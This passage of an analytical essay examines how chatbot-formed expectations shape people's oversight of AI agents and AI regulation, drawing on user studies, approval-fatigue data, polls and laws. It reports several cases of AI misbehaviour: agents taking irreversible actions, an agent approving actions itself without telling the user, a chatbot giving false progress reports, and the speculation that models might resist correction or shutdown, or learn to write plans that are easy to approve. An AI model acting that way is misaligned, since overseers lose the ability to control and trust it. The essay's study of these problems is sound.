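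The researchers list "premature trust" as a separate problem. They use the term for agents that behaved as though users already trusted them, for instance by requesting account access before producing anything, not for users who trusted agents too much. Participants were often wary. One didn't want to hand over a Google password, and another wanted to plan the trip manually first and then compare. A third trusted the agent less because it hadn't asked how many beds or what kind of view to look for. These participants showed no sign that chatbots had taught them to trust AI too readily, although people may be more careful than usual when a researcher is watching.

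The study doesn't show that chatbot habits caused any of these problems, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They had no comparison group and did not test a chatbot. They argue that familiar problems with chatbots have worse consequences with agents. After an unclear request, a chatbot user has to send one more message, but an agent may already have taken a long series of actions, some of them irreversible.

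Each mistake has other plausible explanations. A person who had never seen a chatbot could misread a button labeled "Take Over", and nobody could learn much from a frozen screen. Typing instructions one step at a time might be a habit from chatbots, but people also instruct new employees that way.

Other research on agents has the same gap. Mittal and colleagues classified failures by the agent's actions but did not trace where users' expectations came from. Pochampally and colleagues found that students regretted delegating when OpenClaw acted without showing them first, even if they rated the result as a success. This regret could be a sign of carry-over, since someone used to chatbots would expect to see a draft of an email before it went out, but most people would be just as annoyed with a human assistant who sent an email they hadn't seen.

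A direct test would compare frequent chatbot users with people who have never used one, as both groups try the same agent for the first time. It would be better to recruit only nonusers and randomly give half of them a chatbot for a few months before they all try the agent. If both halves were then equally likely to type only the first step of a task, the habit could not have come from chatbots. About half of US adults still didn't use chatbots in February 2026, so researchers could run this experiment now, but perhaps not for much longer.

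## How expectations affect the oversight of agents

Users can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent has often acted by the time they see the result. The way they supervised chatbots may therefore not work for agents. If their habits were locked in, they would keep supervising agents the same way even after long use. Researchers can test this with records of agent use, although most of these records come from programmers, who took up agents earlier than people in other professions.

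### What an agent's user can check

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. Its user can inspect the new database at the end, approve a plan at the start, or approve each command before the agent runs it. Inspecting the database is closest to reading a chatbot's answer, but by then the agent may have deleted the old records. Reading a plan is also familiar, but it protects the user only if the agent follows the plan. Approving each command can stop a mistake in time, but the user has to understand what the command will do.

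Users often can't tell what they are approving when an agent asks for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that permission prompts show commands but not what the commands will do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports, and in 80 the agent was acting with automatic approval.

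Agents also produce too much text for users to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each instruction from a user led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four instructions, so a user would have to read almost 10,000 words to see everything. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

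Several developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) took a shortcut, judging an agent's work by how good its plan looked and assuming the agent had followed it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes themselves and 67.0% said they check its logs or reasoning, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. People who judge an agent by its plan are still judging a text, as they did with a chatbot, and they can miss a bad step for the same reason the office manager missed the refundable hotel rate.

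### How supervision changes with experience

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

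Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, even when the method they started with is the product's default.

But the figures compare newer accounts with older ones, and people who disliked clicking "approve" may have been less likely to stay. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If eight of the 20 and 12 of the 80 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the share of users who auto-approve has risen from 20% to 40% even though nobody has changed their behavior.

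The interruptions are also weaker evidence of supervision than they seem. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, but users on auto-approval have to interrupt it, so interruptions should rise when people switch to auto-approval, even if they are no more watchful. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

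Some users may have trusted the agent too little. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, expectations lagged behind ability but were catching up within months. However, the inference is based only on the longest turns. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the users and the product were changing during this period.

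Anthropic's internal figures look more like good calibration, since staff relied on Claude Code more as it became more reliable. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These averages can't show whether the interventions they dropped were the unnecessary ones, and people who build an agent have unusually good information about where it fails.

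### Approving without reading

By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An approval rate can't show whether users read the prompts they approve. Suppose two of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user who refuses only those two approves 99.8%, while a careless user who refuses 30 at random approves 97% and has about a 94% chance of approving both dangerous ones. To tell these users apart, a researcher has to know which prompts were dangerous.

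Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

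About 83% of testers approved the command even early in the session, so most of the problem was present before the session could have tired anyone. The testers may have already learned to click through prompts by using other agents, or from years of cookie notices and software installers. The later drop looks like this habit getting stronger, but it may also partly reflect which testers got that far, if people who clicked without reading reached their fiftieth prompt sooner.

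The testers also had little reason to read. They weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Developers with their own projects at stake might do better. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

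People outside the software industry did much better in a different test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and blocked 60% of the others.

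Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions overstepped, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention. Real prompts are often cryptic, and most are for harmless actions. Participants also blocked actions more often when they could easily picture the harm. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport unasked, but only seven let it post publicly that they were traveling.

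Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions that overstepped, they approved 67% of them. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of such actions. Yan did not randomly assign everyone in this group, which weakens the comparison. But people reported feeling highly in control whichever design they used, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to whether her trust is well placed.

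Claude Code's users accept plans much less readily, rejecting 39% of them. Plans arrive one at a time, in ordinary prose, before the agent has done anything, so the chatbot user's habit of reading an answer and asking for changes is useful here. But the 39% figure doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes, because someone may reject a sound plan after changing her mind about what she wants.

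### Trust, fatigue and default settings

Users could approve more of an agent's requests over time because the agent has earned their trust, because they are tired of prompts, or because the product makes approval easy. Each cause would leave different signs and call for a different remedy.

| Why users approve more | How it would show | What would improve calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | Approvals rise over months and fall after visible failures | Showing users the failures they missed |
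| Fatigue | Refusals drop within a session and recover after a break | Fewer prompts, kept for actions that matter |
| Default settings | Behavior changes on the day the company changes the setting | Defaults that match the risk of the task |

Learned trust can be reasonable. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds and always reveals any danger, while repairing the damage from an approved dangerous command takes an hour. Reading then saves time on average as long as the chance of danger is above 10/3,600, or about 0.28%. A user who starts from a uniform prior and has seen *n* prompts, all safe, puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2). After 50 prompts that chance is 1.9%, so she should keep reading until she has seen about 360.

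On these numbers, learned trust can't fully explain why a newcomer stops reading after 50 prompts. Someone who has used agents for months may have passed the 360-prompt threshold long ago. But if a mistake could destroy a week's work (40 hours), the threshold would be about 14,400 prompts. The same approval habit can't suit both cases, so a well-calibrated user has to read some kinds of prompt more carefully than others.

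Of the 107 developers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. More than half (57.0%) were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. Fatigue also played a part, as a third had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About 48% said they read requests carefully. A much smaller share caught the dangerous command in Anthropic's test, though the two groups faced different risks.

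Users who tire of approving an agent's actions can set it to stop asking, and that setting can outlast the session. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything, according to Anthropic, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A rule created out of fatigue still applies when the user moves to a more sensitive project or a new model. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

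Saved rules are the closest thing to lock-in in these records, but a company can override them. On August 14, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as risky, and users' broadest rules do not apply. Approving each action thus became optional about six months after the February report described it as the default. In October, the company announced the same change for most Claude apps. People who had deliberately set a different default kept it, so some early choices survived.

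The change also affects people who have never written code, many of whom may never learn to approve actions one by one. It allows the comparison between two histories to be made with real users. People who joined shortly before August 14 started with manual approval, and people who joined shortly after did not, but both groups can now use the same agent. If the first group still interrupts more or reads more a year later, its early experience has left a lasting difference, *D*. If the groups behave alike, the default influenced them more than any habit the first group formed under manual approval.

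*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. Habits users form with one product may therefore fail with another. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers couldn't set permissions for the remote browser. When they selected "Needs approval" in Claude, it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling them. Watching an agent and interrupting it doesn't always work either, because users of five of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) can't easily intervene until the agent has finished.

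### Whether understanding the system helps

If people supervise AI badly because they misunderstand it, explaining how it works should help. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a writing assistant. Forty-eight people who knew little about such tools used it to write a cover letter. Half first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers put a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions.

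People who had seen the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but they wrote letters with more errors. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The groups didn't differ reliably in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions. Rismani and colleagues think people may have trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it.

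That is possible, but a pilot with eight people had pointed the other way, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted after the explanation and 22% without it. In the main experiment, native English speakers made up 42% of the group that saw the explanation and 67% of the other group, though the researchers found no sign that this accounted for the result. The explanation also described how the assistant worked but not where it went wrong. In the experiment with Marvin, workers did well when they knew which objects Marvin got wrong. A list of an agent's typical failures may help calibration more than an account of how language models produce text.

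Even people who know that an AI makes mistakes may not check it more. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, before agents were widespread. Many users weighed errors against what they gained from chatbots. Teddy, a salesman, thought a small chance of a wrong answer was "worth the risk" if the likely damage was low. This approach is sensible for chatbots and would work for agents too if people raised their estimate of the damage.

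Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that it had nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. Like users of agents, she had relied on reports about work she couldn't see. She kept using the chatbot because it had helped her so much in other ways, but that help was no reason to believe its next progress report. Everyone in the study used a chatbot daily, so people who use them less may be less forgiving.

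### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. An agent's user does less of the work, so she loses practice and no longer follows what is happening. She then approves plans because they read well. If the company treats her approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model on them, that model may learn to write plans that are easy to approve. Lisanne Bainbridge made the first part of this argument in 1983, when she pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

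One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions in the middle of a long process. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The difference from search is a good reason to doubt that old habits will be enough, but it doesn't show that people can't form better ones. Experienced Claude Code users may have begun to do so by watching agents work and interrupting them. Much of the evidence that people lose skills comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation, not from people who have supervised agents for years.

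Losing those skills would make it harder for users to recover when an agent's work goes wrong. Anthropic had a model rate how much each Claude Code user seemed to know about the task. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Experts also delegated more. The agent took about 12 actions for each of their instructions, compared with five for novices. The users who gave the agent the most freedom were therefore also the best able to rescue its work, as they should be if trust is well calibrated. If delegation erodes their expertise, they could keep delegating after losing the knowledge that justified it.

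Auto mode could make this worse, because Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, and users who approve little else will have less practice at reviewing. It could also make this better, because users will have fewer harmless prompts to tire them. An employer could find out which effect is stronger by planting errors among an agent's proposals and counting how many its staff catch, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

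*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar tests, along with records of how long people take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one. It points out that if approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings or the company's policy state. For example, a bank could require a person to approve every payment, but if that person approves them all without checking, the agent in effect decides whom to pay.

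## Whether expectations formed with chatbots constrain law and policy

Expectations formed with chatbots could affect law in two ways. Voters who think of AI as something that answers questions may see little need to control it, which would limit what governments attempt. Governments may also write rules that suit chatbots and leave them in place once people have moved on to agents. Such rules could survive even if every voter had changed her view of AI. For example, a bank that finds its staff approving every payment unread can change its own policy within weeks, but if a law required the approvals, the bank would have to keep collecting them until a legislature changed the law. This is one reason MacAskill and Davidson see so much path dependence in regulation.

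### How laws create their own support

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the effects of existing laws on later politics. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) traces it to the resources and incentives that laws give people, and to the influence of laws on how people understand an issue. After Congress made Civil War pensions more generous, veterans organized to demand further increases. Opponents organize too. New US regulations in the early 1970s covered many industries at once, which led companies from different industries to lobby together.

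Laws also affect what officials know how to do. When the Great Depression began, Sweden already had public works programs it could build on to create jobs. Britain had built its administration around unemployment insurance and found it easier to extend benefits. Similarly, a regulator that spent five years checking whether chatbots identify themselves might have few staff who could test what an agent does with a company's bank account.

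Laws are especially hard to change when people have made commitments that depend on them. US Social Security pays today's pensions out of today's workers' contributions. Suppose each generation of workers pays $100 toward its parents' pensions. A switch to private savings would force one generation to pay that $100 and save another $100 for itself. According to Pierson, this "double-payment problem" made it unthinkable for Ronald Reagan to privatize the system. In Britain, Labour and Conservative governments had kept replacing each other, so the country had no mature pension scheme linked to earnings. Margaret Thatcher could therefore shift pensions a long way toward private provision. The two countries resemble the two histories in the earlier thought experiment, although they also differed in many other ways.

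Pierson took the idea of lock-in from Arthur and treated QWERTY as a proven example. The QWERTY example is doubtful, but the double-payment problem doesn't depend on it.

Rules about chatbots rarely create anything like a double payment. A company that no longer has to display a label can remove it. If these rules prove hard to change, it will more likely be because of the groups and routines that form around them.

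### Whether familiarity has reduced demand for control

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined what predicts support for regulation, using answers from 1,099 US adults to a mid-2023 supplement to the AIMS survey. One set of questions covered slowing AI development, and another covered bans on smarter-than-human AI, the data centers that could train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.79 out of 7 for slowing AI and 4.71 for bans, a little above the midpoint of 4.

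For each predictor, the table shows the difference in support, in standard deviations, between people who were one standard deviation apart on that predictor but alike on the other predictors and on demographics.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
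| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |

People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies, with a correlation of 0.68, and overall they were less keen to slow AI down. Trust in government was associated with more support for regulation only after accounting for people's trust in AI and its makers.

If using chatbots makes people trust AI, it could weaken their support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues found that people who reported more exposure to AI trusted it more (a correlation of 0.49) and were somewhat less keen to slow it down (−0.21). Once the researchers controlled for trust, exposure no longer predicted less support for either policy. This is consistent with exposure reducing support by increasing trust, but also with people who already trust AI choosing to use it more. The exposure measure combined contact with AI systems and contact with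 news about AI, so it only roughly reflects chatbot use.

Even if exposure builds trust, the effect on policy may be limited. In the analysis that left out perceived risk, people who trusted AI 1.6 points more on a 7-point scale supported slowing it down about 0.6 points less. If the relationship were causal and average trust rose by that much, average support would fall from 4.8 to 4.2, still just above the midpoint.

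Public demand for AI regulation has grown along with AI use. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who use AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never do fell from 51% to 38%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 51% of respondents had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

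The five-point rise in demand for regulation is barely larger than the margin of error, but a substantial fall is very unlikely. The polls questioned different people each time, so regular users could have become less keen on regulation while everyone else became keener. Quinnipiac's March figures give some reason to doubt this, because they suggest that people can trust a chatbot's answers and still worry about the technology. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 25% trusted its information most or almost all of the time, and 50% were very concerned about AI. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the shares were 12% and 31%.

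By the autumn, large majorities wanted more control over AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released the same month, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

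Quinnipiac ran its September poll after warnings about rogue AI agents, and that news may explain some of the answers. But opinion on AI's pace was much the same before the autumn. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly".

Political views seem to affect at least one of these worries more than familiarity with chatbots does. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had access to the same chatbots, so any calming or alarming effect of using them must have been weaker than whatever made their views diverge.

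Chatbots may still have affected demand for control. Without them, 85% of Americans might want more regulation, for example, instead of 74%. Demand may also be high because the government has done so little, in which case it would fall once a strict law took effect. But the polls do rule out the idea that everyday use has made the public too comfortable with AI to want it regulated.

### What people want to control

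Chatbots may have more influence on which controls people want. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. Someone who pictures AI as a tool that waits for instructions will naturally worry about who gives them. She might support tough penalties for misuse but see no need for rules about what an agent may do unasked. However, people who have never used a chatbot could also worry more about misuse, for example because they have read about fraud.

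People also want a human to stay involved. Quinnipiac asked people in March how they would want medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. This expectation is about what AI ought to do, so a better product may not change it. A law based on it could require a doctor to approve every reading, but if the doctor approves them all without looking at the scans, patients are still relying on the AI alone.

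The way people talk about AI could also affect which laws they want. Chatbots call themselves "I", and journalists write about what they "think". If such language makes an AI seem responsible for its actions, voters might blame the AI instead of its developer.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of this language with 815 US adults recruited through Prolific. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Most read about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The articles on each subject came in two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version described nobody understanding "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms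 behind them".

The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, and how well safety testing works. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 comparisons favored no effect, and the other was inconclusive.

The results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favored no effect on seven outcomes, including safety testing and the developer's responsibility. Human-like wording may have slightly changed views on whether AI will match human teachers. The results were inconclusive for the other five outcomes, including loss of control and how responsible the AI itself is, which are two of the outcomes most relevant to agents.

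Of the 815 participants, 97 instead read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and they became less positive about its effect on society. This suggests that the other articles' lack of effect was not because people's views were too firm for a few pages to change. Those who read the warnings also became less confident in safety testing, though this result is weaker because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. The warnings did not change how responsible participants thought users and developers were for harm. The content of an article seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

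Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure could have effects that one session does not. Still, their result matches the Corion experiments, in which describing an AI as autonomous did not increase support for banning advanced AI. People's beliefs about what an AI is seem only loosely connected to the laws they want.

### Rules written with chatbots in mind

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a disclosure duty that fits chatbots well. If an AI system interacts directly with people, the company must design it so that they know by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission put almost the same duty in its draft of April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so expectations formed with ChatGPT can't have produced it.

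The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI covers some agents, because the Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that acts with considerable autonomy. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers should learn that the caller is an AI. If it books through a web form, there may be nobody to inform.

The duty also does little for the agent's own user. The office manager who asked an agent to book twelve hotel rooms already knew it was an AI, but she needed to know that it had passed over a refundable rate. The Act separately requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, but not in ordinary hotel bookings.

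California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers only companion chatbots. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as some video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

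Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind her at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that she should take a break.

Whether this law covers an agent depends on how the agent relates to people, not on what it can do. The law probably excludes a coding agent that can delete a company's database but doesn't chat with users. It probably covers a friendly assistant that remembers its user's troubles, even if the assistant also pays her bills. The law would then govern the assistant's conversation with her about suicide but not a mistaken payment. And if the assistant works overnight for a 16-year-old, nobody would be there to see a reminder to take a break.

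Neither law was meant to solve every problem with AI, so these gaps aren't evidence of lock-in. They would be if the existing rules prevented better ones, which could happen if legislators believed that a label had dealt with the problem or if companies persuaded them that a second set of rules would be excessive. But legislators can also add new rules without replacing old ones. In 2018, California passed a law against using undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying something or to influence their votes. In 2025, legislators kept that law and added another for companion chatbots.

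### How hard the rules are to change

Amending the AI Act usually takes a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the European Parliament and the Council. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must normally vote in favor. The original Act took more than three years to go from draft to law. The Act requires regular reviews, and by August 2028 the Commission must assess whether to change the list of systems that need extra transparency.

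Governments don't always wait for such a review. In November 2025, 15 months after the Act came into force, the Commission proposed amendments that included delaying the rules for high-risk AI. Many companies had not finished preparing for those rules, so a delay suited them. Once they have hired staff and bought software to comply, some may prefer to keep the rules, particularly if smaller rivals find compliance harder.

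California's legislature can amend Senate Bill 243 by a majority vote in both houses and with the governor's signature. If voters had passed the law as a ballot initiative, the legislature would need their approval to amend it, unless the initiative said otherwise. Even an ordinary law may be politically hard to weaken, though. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives users and their lawyers a reason to defend the law. Its supporters also included Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Policy feedback could therefore keep protections for chatbot users in place, but legislators would have little reason to remove them just because agents need other rules.

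### When lawmakers have changed course

The AI Act changed considerably before it became law. The 2021 draft mostly regulated AI by its intended use, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. This approach poorly suited models with many uses, and the draft had no separate rules for them. National governments began adding text about general-purpose AI in late 2021. The Parliament proposed duties for the developers of such models in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made them famous.

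A chapter of the final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable ones to also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission can change that threshold without reopening the Act, although the Parliament or the Council can object. These rules apply to the model whether a company uses it in a chatbot or an agent, so they are less likely to become outdated when people switch products.

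This is good evidence that a chatbot's sudden popularity can broaden lawmakers' view of AI rather than narrowing it. It is weaker evidence that lawmakers can revise a law already in force, because no company had yet built its procedures around the draft. The disclosure duty also survived the negotiations almost unchanged, and lawmakers dealt with the new technology by adding a chapter.

The US Congress has no comprehensive AI law to revise. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions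 against third parties.

The proposals show that chatbots haven't limited what Congress can imagine, because a legislator who thought of AI only as a machine for answering questions would hardly write a rule about its unintended actions. They don't show whether chatbots limit what Congress will pass. Public opinion doesn't seem to be the obstacle to passing a law, given that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards. Mistrust of politicians may be part of the obstacle. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a politician may doubt that voters would reward a new law.

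None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed one, California could still enforce its companion-chatbot law while a federal regulator tested the models behind both chatbots and agents.

### A company sets a norm on purpose

Companies can also try to set a norm for users without waiting for legislators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban took effect on November 12 and, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), applies only in extreme cases, not to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research.

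Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. The case for the ban on cruelty to chatbots is that it barely restricts users, since almost nobody needs to be cruel to a chatbot, and it could prevent a real wrong if the models can suffer. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2025, when it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations.

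Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, which would mean that the ban protects nobody. TechSpot reported in December that he had also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. In a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he had warned that people would campaign for the rights of AI that merely seems conscious.

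Much of this dispute is about whether the precaution could do serious harm. If Suleyman is right about training, a model might resist correction or shutdown to protect itself, which would be far worse than a few closed accounts. But the ban restricts users, and a company could enforce it without teaching its models anything about their welfare. Later models might still learn about the ban from news stories in their training data. Researchers could test Suleyman's claim by training two copies of a model, only one of them on documents about its welfare, and comparing how readily each accepts correction.

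Suleyman's worry about campaigns for AI rights is partly a prediction that policies will shape public opinion. A company's rule against cruelty to its AI suggests to users that the AI can suffer, even if the company says it doesn't know. But even reading outright that Corion was sentient made people only somewhat more likely to think AIs deserve good treatment. A rule that few users will encounter should have a smaller effect, unless publicity about it reaches many more people.

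The ban also suits chatbots better than agents, because a user can insult a chatbot for hours but may give an agent only a few instructions and leave it to work. If agents do have interests, the important questions might be how long they run and what companies make them do, which a norm about polite conversation wouldn't address.

Some legislatures have already taken the opposite side. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. If people later come to see agents as beings with interests, company rules such as Anthropic's ban could change within weeks, while these laws could stay in force until legislators repealed them.
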